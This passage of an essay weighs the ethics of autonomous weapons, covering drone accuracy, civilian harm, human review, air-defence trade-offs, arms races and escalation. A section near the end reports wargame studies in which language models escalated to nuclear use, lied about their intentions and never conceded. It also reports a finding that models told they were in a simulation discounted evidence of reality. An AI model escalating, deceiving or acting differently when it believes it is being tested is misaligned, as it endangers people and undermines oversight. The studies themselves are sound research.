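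A machine's lack of anger is also a more doubtful benefit than it looks. Schwarz and Renic's *Crimes of Dispassion* draws on Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and the philosopher Günther Anders, who both feared that handing human work to machines would make killing more systematic and lead to more of it. Anger explains why a soldier beats a prisoner, but calm people can draw up a policy of bombing a city, and a machine would carry it out without hesitation.

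### Hitting the object and choosing the object

Most measurements made since Arkin's work come from Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025) cites interviews in which drone operators said that most missions with small, cheap drones have a success rate of only 10 to 15%. Even highly skilled pilots typically manage 30 to 50%. The paper estimates that automatic guidance raises the success rate from around 10 to 20% to around 70 to 80%, so one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine.

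The improvement is large because manual control can fail in the last few hundred metres. Jammers around a valuable vehicle can cut the pilot's signal within 200 to 300 metres of it, and the video may reach the pilot two or three seconds late. With automatic guidance, the pilot finds the target, confirms it and locks on while the drone is still outside the jammed area. Software then steers the drone the rest of the way, with or without a radio link.

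A person has therefore already chosen the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon in the Department of Defense's sense. The figures show that software steers better than most pilots under jamming, but they don't measure how well it chooses targets. They also come from interviews with officers and manufacturers rather than from an independent trial, and the standard for a hit is loose. Operators expect the drone to land within what they call a "reasonable radius", so it will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

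Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions* reports a more recent figure from the president of the American company Shield AI, who has said that munitions using its software hit their targets at least 75% of the time in real conflicts. The figure is a manufacturer's claim about its own product and, like the earlier figure, it measures how often weapons hit their targets, not how many people they wrongly kill.

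Wood gives the anti-radiation missile as an example of a weapon that can accurately hit the wrong target. It generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view and destroys it. Most such missiles cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter, so one fired into an area containing both may hit the civilian one. Wood calls this "predictable misbehavior" and blames the user, since the missile did what it always does.

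Newer software can tell more kinds of object apart. CSIS describes a Ukrainian kit, ZIR, that can recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks, and lock on from a kilometre away with a precision of about 90 centimetres. But that precision doesn't help determine whether a minivan is carrying ammunition or children. The kit's maker is working towards a drone that would find and attack targets by itself, but there is no public figure for how often the software confuses one kind of object with another.

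Better steering can increase the number of wrongful strikes. Suppose 4% of the drones an army launches are heading for something that is not a lawful target, and that these drones are as likely to reach their targets as the rest. If steering improves and the army launches the same number of drones, more of that 4% will reach their targets.

| | 1,000 drones, 15% hit | 1,000 drones, 75% hit | 200 drones, 75% hit |
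|---|---|---|---|
| Right objects hit | 144 | 720 | 144 |
| Wrong objects hit | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| Drones that miss | 850 | 250 | 50 |

If the army uses the better guidance to destroy the same 144 targets with fewer drones, civilians almost certainly benefit. The drones still hit six wrong objects, but 800 fewer go astray, some of which would have exploded near somebody. If the army launches as many drones as before, it hits five times as many wrong objects, because more of the drones aimed at people whom the pilots wrongly chose now reach them. Whether that harm outweighs the benefit of 600 fewer stray drones depends on where the strays would have come down.

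### What is known about civilian harm

The public evidence on civilian harm from autonomous weapons consists of a few incidents. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concluded in April that Russia had probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat and was continuing to deploy it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian analysts had found no parts in intercepted V2Us that would let an operator control them. Bondar later called the July strike on Zaporizhzhia the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone causing civilian deaths, The Insider reported. Both statements can be true, because the earlier casualties may have been injuries or undocumented deaths, but this uncertainty makes it hard to count civilian harm with confidence.

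The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia do not give an error rate either, because the total number of autonomous drones Russia launched there is not public. Ukraine says Russia had been testing them there since May, and Meduza reports that they came in waves and that some failed to explode. There would be one known death for every ten drones if Russia launched 30, but one for every thousand if it launched 3,000. A comparison with piloted drones would also require their death rate against similar targets. And since the apparent target was a petrol station, the deaths are weak evidence of how well the software can tell soldiers from civilians.

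In August 2026, Meduza noted that no one had reported any deaths from Ukraine's tests in occupied Crimea. That is weak evidence of safety, since outsiders can hardly investigate there.

The error rate of human pilots is nearly as obscure. Ukrainian drones hit more than 800,000 targets between January and late June 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026), a report on figures from the Ukrainian side. If pilots chose wrongly in 1% of those cases, that would be about 8,000 wrongful strikes, and at 0.1% it would be about 800. There is no public figure for the true rate, so a manufacturer could prove that its drone makes a mistake once in every 200 strikes and still not know whether the drone does better or worse than the pilots it was meant to replace.

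### Why reliability is not one number

Even complete data would not produce a single score for a weapon. Wood argues that the useful question is whether a weapon is reliable for a given task when a given person uses it. The setting matters, as the example of the drone sent to a city showed, but so does the user, who is easier to overlook. A dog's owner may be able to predict behaviour that baffles a stranger. A trained marine who regularly clears the sand out of a rifle may get better results in a desert than a novice gets in a laboratory.

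Short training is an advertised advantage of automatic guidance, but it looks less attractive if operators need to know when the guidance is likely to fail. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day, which lets many more people operate them. Someone with half an hour's training can probably make the drone hit what it has locked on to, but is less likely to know which objects confuse it or when the enemy has changed its decoys since the last software update. A test with experienced operators would therefore overstate how reliable the drone is for most of the people who will use it.

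Wood's argument also counts against the claim that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to use anywhere. He describes an army sending a weapon to clear an enemy trench, with firm limits on where it can go and for how long. If the trench is purely military, Wood thinks it may be permissible to leave the weapon unsupervised, since an artillery crew shelling the same trench would not reconsider each shell either. The example is persuasive as long as nobody in the trench is trying to surrender, although artillery could also kill people who are surrendering.

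### A person with the machine

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a 27-hour battle. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, but his men fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

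Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, treats this as a reason to keep a human in charge, even though his platoon had elite soldiers, good radios and constant air support, and he still got it wrong. Arkin could have used the story to illustrate his own argument. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he objects to letting software make the decision instead of informing it. He allows that machines may be able to decide on the open ocean or high in the air, where there is little to cause confusion. In a ruined street, he argues, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and only a person can judge which.

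One mistake cannot prove that people judge such scenes better than machines, and Ramos has no figures for how often either gets them wrong. But his account does expose an error in the usual comparison, which is between a machine and a soldier who has no software to help. An army that can afford an autonomous weapon can usually afford to give a soldier the same software.

Comparing autonomous weapons only with unaided soldiers leaves out a third option, in which a person reviews the strikes a machine proposes. Suppose that unaided soldiers choose the wrong target in 80 of every 1,000 strikes, and that a machine does so in 40. If a reviewer catches half of the machine's 40 wrong strikes and mistakenly rejects 5% of the 960 right ones, the army carries out 20 wrong strikes and 912 right ones. Compared with using the machine alone, review prevents 20 wrongful strikes and lets 48 real targets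 go. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the relative weight of the two kinds of mistake.

A reviewer who approves everything adds nothing, and one who overrules the machine at the wrong moments could make things worse. A person also can't review strikes by a drone with no radio link. So adding a reviewer will not always help, but anyone who argues for removing the person should have to show that the machine does better alone than with a competent reviewer. Wood similarly says that because people will always choose where to send these weapons and how to maintain them, the fair comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones.

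### A lower rate and a higher total

A weapon with a lower error rate can still kill more people by mistake if it is used more often. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks with an error rate of 4%, and each error kills two civilians. Then 80 civilians die (1,000 × 0.04 × 2). If a new weapon halves the error rate to 2% but the army carries out 5,000 attacks, 200 civilians die (5,000 × 0.02 × 2). To keep deaths at 80 with five times as many attacks, the error rate would have to fall to a fifth of its original level, or 0.8%.

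Attacks are likely to become more frequent because guided drones need fewer attempts per target, their operators need less training, and the attacker's soldiers stay out of reach. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Ukraine wanted to expand AI guidance to at least half of the drones it bought that year, or about a million drones, each three or four times as likely to hit as a remote-controlled one. Making half of a fixed number of drones four times as likely to hit would multiply total hits by two and a half. The article's estimate of "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" would also require far more flights.

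A defender of the weapon could object that the figure of 200 deaths ignores how much more the army achieved. In the example it made 960 correct attacks with the old weapon and 4,900 with the new one, so there was one civilian death for every 12 correct attacks before and one for about every 25 afterwards. If the extra attacks end the war sooner, they may also save civilians whom the calculation leaves out. But the defender has to show that the extra attacks did shorten the war, because both sides may acquire the same drones and simply destroy each other's equipment faster.

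The extra attacks might also replace deadlier ones. Suppose the army would otherwise have shelled the same targets with artillery and killed 150 civilians. The old total is then 80 + 150 = 230, and the new weapon has saved 30 lives. If the extra attacks replaced nothing, and the army made them only because they had become cheap and safe, the new weapon has killed 120 more civilians than the old one would have, despite having half the error rate. A government that wants to show that its drones spare civilians would therefore need to publish how many attacks it makes, how often they go wrong, and what it would have done without the drones.

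## When is waiting for a human the greater wrong?

Not firing can kill people too. When a missile is heading for a block of flats, the crew of an air-defence battery may have only seconds to shoot it down, and they can lose them waiting for an officer to confirm that it is hostile. Soldiers can also die on missions their army could have given to a machine. Some philosophers conclude that keeping a person in control is sometimes the morally worse choice. Their case grew out of an argument about remote-controlled drones.

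### Strawser's principle and Riesen's extension

Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher and former air force officer, argued in 2010 that it is wrong to order people to risk their lives for nothing. Under his "principle of unnecessary risk" (quoted in Olsthoorn's 2022 *Killing from a Safe Distance*), anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not violate the demands of justice, make the world worse, or expose that person to a risk of death. An exception is made for the risk of death only if it helps achieve the goal in a way no safer means could.

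Suppose a commander can destroy an enemy radar with either a piloted aircraft or a drone. Both would work equally well, but the pilot would have a 1 in 50 chance of dying. Sending the pilot would add that risk for no benefit, so the commander must send the drone. Strawser concludes that a military acting justly has a duty to replace crewed aircraft with drones wherever it can without losing significant capability.

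The duty depends on whether the cause is good. In UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*, Strawser's examples of justified use are Poland defending itself against Germany in the Second World War and Kuwait defending itself against Iraq. An invader can't appeal to the principle, because conquest is not a good goal. Strawser opposes drones that operate without a pilot. "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible," he said. He treats his principle as a strong reason but not an absolute one, and he thinks the objections to autonomous weapons override it.

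Erich Riesen thinks Strawser was wrong to count only the risk of death. A drone pilot in Nevada is unlikely to be shot, but can still suffer depression, guilt or post-traumatic stress. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Riesen's post on the Blog of the APA, extends Strawser's principle to psychological risk and to moral risk, meaning the risk of becoming blameworthy for something terrible. Riesen argues that if an autonomous weapon follows the laws of war as reliably as the average weapon with a person in the loop, and spares soldiers these harms, a state fighting a just war has a strong reason to use it. The autonomous weapon only has to match the other's reliability, because the benefit to soldiers then favors using it.

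To show that sparing people blame is worthwhile, Riesen imagines a drone strike that would kill three terrorist leaders and three civilians. Either one commander decides whether to strike, or a panel of eleven votes in secret. Even if both are equally likely to decide correctly, Riesen prefers the panel because he thinks the badness of blame, like that of pain, grows faster than its amount. If it grew with the square of the amount, for instance, one person carrying 11 units would bear a burden of 121, while eleven people carrying one unit each would bear a total of 11. He argues that autonomous weapons would similarly spread the blame for a mistake among designers, testers, regulators and commanders.

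The argument is weakest in assuming that sharing the blame doesn't affect the quality of the decision, because people who share responsibility may check less carefully. Riesen grants that this could happen with drone pilots, but says it can't affect how a machine behaves. However, it can affect how engineers and testers behave, and the machine's behavior depends on them. It is also unknown whether operators would suffer less.

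Riesen adds that a machine has no life to lose, so an army could order it to use non-lethal force where a frightened soldier would shoot to kill. He cites John Canning's hope for a machine that attacks weapons instead of the people holding them. But Riesen acknowledges that remotely piloted machines have the same advantage.

### Shifting the risk to civilians

Neither Strawser nor Riesen would permit an army to protect its soldiers by endangering civilians. Strawser rules out unjust means, and Riesen requires the machine to follow the laws of war as well as human-controlled weapons do. In practice, armies do protect their soldiers this way. Olsthoorn writes that about 500 civilians died in the Kosovo war of 1999, while NATO lost nobody. The military ethicist Martin Cook observed that NATO's pilots would have bombed more precisely if they had flown lower, at greater risk to themselves.

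In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer argues that soldiers must try to prevent civilian deaths, not merely avoid intending them, and must accept some danger to themselves, within limits, to do so. Suppose we expect four soldiers and two civilians to die if soldiers clear a village, and five civilians but no soldiers to die if autonomous drones do it. The drones would reduce total expected deaths from six to five, but they would make each civilian two and a half times as likely to die.

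Simpson and Müller would forbid this, but they note that military ethicists disagree. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin propose that soldiers may use tactics that raise the risk to civilians on the enemy's side to lower their own. Walzer and Jeff McMahan are among those who reject this. If Kasher and Yadlin are right, autonomous weapons could be permissible even in some cases where they put civilians in more danger than soldiers would.

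The critics seem to have the better case. A state owes its soldiers protection, especially conscripts who had no choice about fighting. But the soldiers are armed and trained, and they bring the danger into the village, while the villagers have done nothing to lose their claim to safety. If the drones would kill only one civilian and no soldiers, however, the villagers would have no reason to complain that the soldiers gained more than they did.

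Walzer's rule also shouldn't require soldiers to take risks that help nobody. Olsthoorn points out that a drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft and give its operators a clearer view, so it may protect both the pilot and the people below. Refusing to use it would endanger both groups only to show the army's courage. However, taking the operator out of the decision as well doesn't give anybody a clearer view, so it needs a different justification, such as the risk that the enemy would jam the radio link or that a person would respond too slowly.

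### What a last look can cost

Giving a person a final chance to stop an attack might prevent a mistake, but MacIntosh (2021) argues in *Fire and Forget* that it can also do great harm. A weapon that pauses for approval may stop fewer attackers. A radio link that lets its owners recall it may also let the enemy take it over. And a commander may judge worse in the confusion of battle than when calmly planning the attack. MacIntosh thinks "meaningful moral control" is what matters, by which he means that the right thing happens, whether a person or a machine brings it about. He says people would choose a good robot that would not kill an innocent over a bad person who would.

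MacIntosh thinks commanders should reconsider a plan when they learn new facts, such as that many more people will die than they had expected. But a pang of compassion should not change their minds if they foresaw it when they made the plan and decided then to resist it.

However, compassion can also teach people what justice requires. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum suggests that someone who plans to kill for the sake of justice, and then cannot face doing it, may come to see that justice requires mercy. MacIntosh replies that people can often learn the same lesson afterwards, by interviewing witnesses or studying film of the attack. Learning it then may save later targets, but it is too late for the person already killed.

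His argument is more convincing when there is little left to find out about a target. One of his examples is a weapon that defends an aircraft carrier by shooting down whatever appears on its radar, starting with large, fast, close objects that don't return a civilian identification signal. "Nothing needs to be over an aircraft carrier," he writes, "and anything there is an enemy." The carrier's own aircraft are an exception, and an airliner with a broken transponder might be another. So even here, the case for firing without waiting for a human depends on what else is in the sky.

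### A battery that guards a town

In a hypothetical case, an air-defence battery guards a town, and each hostile object that gets through kills three people. If the battery fires without human confirmation, 5% of hostile objects get through, but if it waits for a person to confirm each one, 20% do. Waiting therefore causes an average of 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 additional deaths per hostile object.

Firing unaided has a cost too. It raises the chance of shooting down an airliner with 150 people on board from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 for each track. That is an extra 0.00009 × 150 = 0.0135 expected deaths per track, averaged over all tracks. If h is the share of tracks that are hostile, unaided fire saves lives on balance only if

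0.45h > 0.0135, and so h > 0.03.

More than about 3% of tracks must be hostile. The table gives the expected deaths for every 1,000 tracks.

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Battery waits for a person | Battery fires unaided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (peacetime) | about 2 | about 15 |
| 3% | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 30% (battle) | about 182 | 60 |

Requiring human confirmation leads to about 120 more deaths in the battle but saves about 13 lives in peacetime. The battery is the same in both cases, so nobody can judge whether its automatic mode is justified without knowing where and when a commander plans to use it. If the crew leaves it in that mode after a ceasefire, a setting that saved lives during the battle can start causing more deaths than it prevents.

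The break-even point also depends on the other numbers. It would fall to 0.3% if each hostile track that got through killed 30 people instead of three, and rise to 9% if a well-drilled crew could confirm targets fast enough to let only 10% of hostile tracks through. A commander may have better options than always waiting or never waiting. Closing the airspace to airliners removes most of the risk of firing unaided. The battery could also fire unaided at objects moving faster than any airliner and wait for a person to confirm the slower ones.

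In *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019), four groups of Dutch military, legal, technical and ethics experts judged a similar scenario, in which Russia was about to bomb a border town of 56,000 people. NATO had rooftop guns that could react in time only if they fired on their own at aircraft crossing the border. The groups broadly agreed that NATO should deploy them, and one said it would be "unethical not to". Their main reasons were that the system was defensive and that NATO had warned Russia about it. They also worried about shooting down airliners, as air-defence crews have done before, and one group wanted the system to mark each aircraft as a warning and fire only if the aircraft ignored it.

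The same experts refused to let autonomous ground robots with lethal lasers patrol around a Dutch army camp, even though the alternative was to send exhausted soldiers out to guard it. Their chief objection was that the Dutch troops had borrowed the robots from Denmark and did not know what would make them fire. A commander who doesn't know this can't estimate the chance of a wrongful killing, and so can't do the calculation.

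### Killing and letting die

So far the calculation has treated every death alike, but many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. Pushing a stranger into a river seems worse than failing to pull one out, even if the stranger drowns either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, deny that there is a moral difference, while almost all their opponents say there is one. Denying it has the uncomfortable implication that there would be no moral objection to bombing innocent civilians whenever that minimised total deaths in a war.

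If the battery shoots down an airliner, its crew has killed the passengers, whereas if a missile gets through while the crew waits, the crew has failed to stop the enemy from killing the townspeople. If a death the crew causes counts ten times as much as one it fails to prevent, the harm from firing unaided rises from 0.0135 to 0.135 per track, and the break-even point rises from 3% to 30%. Even the battle in the table only just reaches that point.

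Others would object to using a multiplier at all. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* describes the common view that there seem to be constraints against doing harm even when it is the only way to prevent harm. But such a constraint can't forbid every risk of killing. An ambulance driver who speeds to a hospital might hit a pedestrian, and even the battery that waits has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying an airliner. A constraint that people could live by would almost always forbid shooting down an airliner on purpose, but would allow small risks of doing so by mistake.

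The distinction between doing and allowing harm is harder to apply when a machine does the firing. Woollard argues in *The New Trolley Problem* that driverless cars differ from human drivers in ways that affect both how the distinction applies and how much it matters. Like a driverless car, an air-defence battery is not a moral agent, so what matters is what the people who control it do or allow.

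A commander who switches the battery to automatic seems to be doing whatever harm it then causes. If a commander posts a soldier on a road and the soldier shoots a child, the soldier's own choice comes between the order and the death. But if nobody is watching the battery, no one makes another choice before it fires, so the commander who switched it on is more like someone who sets a trap.

The commander and crew were assigned to protect the town, so they have a duty to prevent harm to it, even if leaving the battery on manual may only allow that harm. In the same way, a lifeguard who lets a swimmer drown has done something much worse than a passer-by who does the same, because the lifeguard had taken on the job of saving people. A multiplier that would be reasonable for a passer-by is therefore probably too high for the crew, which strengthens the case for letting the battery fire on its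 own.

The hardest case is an officer who switches the battery on in the morning, sees it about to fire at an airliner in the afternoon, and does not press the stop button. Not pressing the button looks like allowing harm, but the officer's own act began the killing. Philosophers call this allowing oneself to have done harm. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, report Jason Hanna's argument that it does not fit easily under either doing or allowing harm. Promising arguments that it is worse than merely allowing harm seem to make it as bad as doing harm, and promising arguments that it is less bad than doing harm seem to make it no worse than merely allowing it.

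In practice, the duties of the officer's post may matter more than the philosophy. If a second officer had taken over at noon and had never switched anything on, few people would judge that officer much more lightly than the first for watching as the battery fired, because both had the job of stopping it.

### When the enemy will not wait

A state that would prefer to keep people in control may fear that its enemies won't. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal write that an arms race compels countries to adopt autonomous systems, largely because adversaries could use them to gain a significant military advantage. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* goes further, calling it "morally imperative" for the United States and other democracies to develop, field and, if necessary, use such weapons.

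The argument could justify using the weapons, meaning that their use was right in the circumstances, or only excuse it, meaning that it was wrong but the people responsible deserve less blame. It works as a justification for an invaded country whose crews can't approve interceptions as fast as the enemy sends drones, if no other defence would hold and the interceptors endanger hardly anybody except the attackers. The enemy's drones have then raised both the share of tracks that are hostile and the harm that waiting would do, so the calculation for the battery already supports firing without human approval.

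It is much weaker as a justification for a drone that hunts people in an enemy town. The civilians there did not launch the enemy's drones, and they keep their rights whatever their government does. Abstaining would also avoid harm, because the deaths that one side's drones cause come on top of the deaths that the other side's cause. This differs from an arms dealer refusing a sale, where another dealer may make it and the same people die.

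A government may have an excuse for sending out a barely tested drone if its army is about to collapse. It should still admit that the resulting deaths were wrongful and compensate the families. The excuse is weaker if the government had years to test the drone and chose to hurry. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that races create pressure to deploy AI systems before adequate safety testing, so fear of an enemy can predictably lead to bad judgement, even when it is also a reason to act.

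Both sides can also make the argument at the same time. Suppose two rivals, A and B, each expect the following numbers of their own people to die in a war between them. The figures are again invented.

| | B abstains | B fields autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | A loses 100, B loses 100 | A loses 200, B loses 60 |
| A fields autonomous weapons | A loses 60, B loses 200 | A loses 150, B loses 150 |

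Whatever B does, A loses fewer people by fielding the weapons: 60 instead of 100 if B doesn't field them, and 150 instead of 200 if B does. The same is true of B. But if both field them, each loses 150 people, compared with 100 if neither does. So the argument supports fielding the weapons only as long as the two can't reach an agreement that each could trust the other to keep, and it gives both a strong reason to seek one.

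Requiring a just cause could break the symmetry between the two sides, because an invader has no right to win and so can't justify its weapons by arguing that it would lose without them. But governments rarely believe their own cause is unjust, so this condition will restrain few of them. Strawser's principle has the same limitation.

In 2015, Simpson and Müller rejected the claim that a ban is hopeless because others will build the weapons anyway. They noted that many states had given up anti-personnel landmines under the 1997 treaty, and they argued for acting early because people find it easier to forgo a future advantage than to give up one they already rely on. Both points are now somewhat weaker. Russia and Ukraine have reportedly flown autonomous drones in combat, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of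 the threat from Russia. But a state can still offer to give up a weapon if its rivals do the same, and one that refuses even to negotiate can hardly keep claiming that its enemies leave it no choice.

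## What dangers reach beyond the single attack?

Autonomous weapons could do harm even if every strike hit a lawful target and endangered hardly any civilians, because their spread could make wars more common, harder to stop, or easier for a tyrant to win. The two rivals who each lost 150 people instead of 100 are a simple case, since neither made a mistake. Antibiotics can do similar harm. A doctor who prescribes one may do right by the patient, but when thousands of doctors do the same, bacteria become resistant and later patients die.

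### Starting a war and widening one

Governments fear the public's reaction when their soldiers die. A government that can fight without risking its soldiers' lives may go to war for weaker reasons. Remotely piloted drones offer a way to test this, because they already keep the pilot out of danger.

For *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, Walsh and Schulzke (2015) gave more than 3,000 Americans descriptions of fictional conflicts in which the United States would use drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, for goals ranging from fighting terrorists to protecting civilians. Drones raised support for war whatever the goal, but only slightly, by about as much as support differed between men and women. That could matter when the public is closely divided, but it would seldom turn a majority against war into a majority for it.

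Once a crisis has begun, using drones seems to limit escalation. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this pattern with 28 people with military experience, who played seven games about a fictional border dispute. The scenarios were identical except that some teams lost a drone and others lost an aircraft with four people aboard. All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes in return, while none of the four that lost a drone did.

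Seven games are very few, but a larger survey points the same way. In CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, an experiment from 2016, about 52% of the American public sample would send drones into disputed territory, and about 42% would send crewed aircraft. If the other side sent a drone, 72% would shoot it down, compared with 45% for a crewed plane. After losing a drone of their own, 23% would escalate by shooting down the enemy's next military aircraft, compared with 64% after losing a crewed one. (Among Indian respondents, the last difference was too small to be statistically significant.)

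If we treat these shares as rough probabilities, a drone flight leads to escalation 17% of the time (0.72 × 0.23) and a crewed flight 29% of the time (0.45 × 0.64). Drones would therefore cause more escalation overall only if a state flew them more than about 1.7 times as often, which it could easily do because drones are cheap. Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* is more pessimistic, pointing to Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh, Syria and Ukraine, where armed drones played a dominant part in wars between states.

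The calming effect also exists only because the side that lost the drone lost no people. When a drone kills people, their government has as much reason for anger as if a pilot had killed them.

Remote pilots are already safe, so autonomy probably matters here mainly because a state that needs fewer skilled pilots can launch more drones. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg leaves open what greater autonomy will do.

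Force that puts fewer soldiers at risk can also help victims. In 1994, the United States did little to stop the genocide in Rwanda, partly because 18 American soldiers had died in a battle in Mogadishu six months earlier. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that drones could make humanitarian intervention easier, and in their experiment drones increased support for it. Drones might even prevent some wars. The political scientist Amy Zegart argues in Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* that armed drones make a threat to keep fighting more believable, because a state can more easily carry it out.

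This is a serious reply, but making war easier encourages unjust wars as well as just ones. If a justified intervention saves 10,000 lives and an unjustified war kills 30,000 people, more than three in four of the extra wars would have to be justified for the change to save lives overall. Autonomous weapons are also poorly suited to many rescues. The killers in Rwanda often used machetes and stood among their victims, and no target profile could have distinguished the two groups. The argument works better for a small country facing a column of tanks.

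### When machines answer machines

Two opposing autonomous systems can start a fight that nobody ordered. Suppose a weapon on a border mistakes a stray drone for an attack and fires once. For each incoming shot, country A's weapons fire back *a* shots on average, and country B's fire back *b*. If *a* × *b* is less than 1, the exchange dies out. If both numbers are 1.2, it grows, and the twentieth reply contains about 38 shots. At three seconds per reply, that takes one minute, and an officer might need longer to find out what happened.

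A cautious country can prevent this on its own. If *b* is 1.5, A can set *a* at 0.6, which brings the product down to 0.9. But A then responds more weakly to a real attack, and it has to guess *b*, because B keeps its software secret.

There is no public record of autonomous weapons starting such a spiral. The usual comparison is with the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive prices down sharply within minutes. A five-second pause in trading one important contract helped stop the fall. Nobody can impose a pause on two armies the way a stock exchange can on all its traders.

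Human judgment has sometimes slowed escalation in war. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on. Yet a state may want to remove this human check. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. Their earlier experiments suggest that a threat backed by an automated system may be more credible because people have less control over it. So far, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

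Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, point out that physical weapons depend on fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so a single rogue machine is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. They worry more about software weapons, which can copy themselves. The need for supplies limits how long machines can fight without people, but people could still escalate the conflict, since after a minute of shooting each government may believe that the other has attacked.

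### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also studied escalation by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models each run 14-day simulations of eight nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

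Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, showed that small changes could greatly reduce escalation. They repeated part of the experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B, and scored each action from −2 for peacemaking to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score per nation fell from 6.37 to 3.33 when they made the model's answers less random, and to 2.76 when they added a short instruction to think about de-escalation first. Some escalation remained, and a commander who wanted an aggressive adviser could just as easily add the opposite instruction.

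Newer models in a harder game were much more aggressive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced their intentions, and were free to lie. The models fired tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited battlefield use, in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something.

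Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit, although the scenarios differed in other ways. Payne also programmed occasional accidents, which replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from these accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

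Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found more restraint. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22% of answers. The answers were also unstable: when the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases, and in 24% the model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The study had no human comparison group.

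GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Jensen and colleagues asked a single question, while Payne's players faced an opponent who remembered earlier moves, and one of them had to win. A model that rejects nuclear war when asked about it directly may still escalate to it step by step. But real leaders can also call allies or settle for a draw, and Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial. League and Dawson (2026) ran a similar wargame and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation.

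None of these models controlled a weapon. A drone that searches camera images for propane tanks has no strategy and can't decide to threaten anybody. The studies are more relevant to software that advises commanders or might one day direct many weapons at once.

Even if the models were aggressive only because they recognised the scenario as a game, a model that mistook a real crisis for an exercise might behave the same way. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that in cybersecurity tests, its models, which had been told they were in a simulation, discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. These tests don't show how often a military system would make this mistake, and the finding doesn't apply to simple target-recognition software.

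### One fault in every copy

Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1% chance of wrongly killing one civilian on a given night, and their mistakes are independent. On average, ten civilians die each night, and the chance of 25 or more deaths is below 1 in 10,000. Now suppose 1,000 drones run the same software, and there is a 1% chance each night that something unexpected, such as a new type of ambulance, makes each drone kill one civilian. The average is still ten deaths a night, but the deaths come 1,000 at a time, on about one night in 100.

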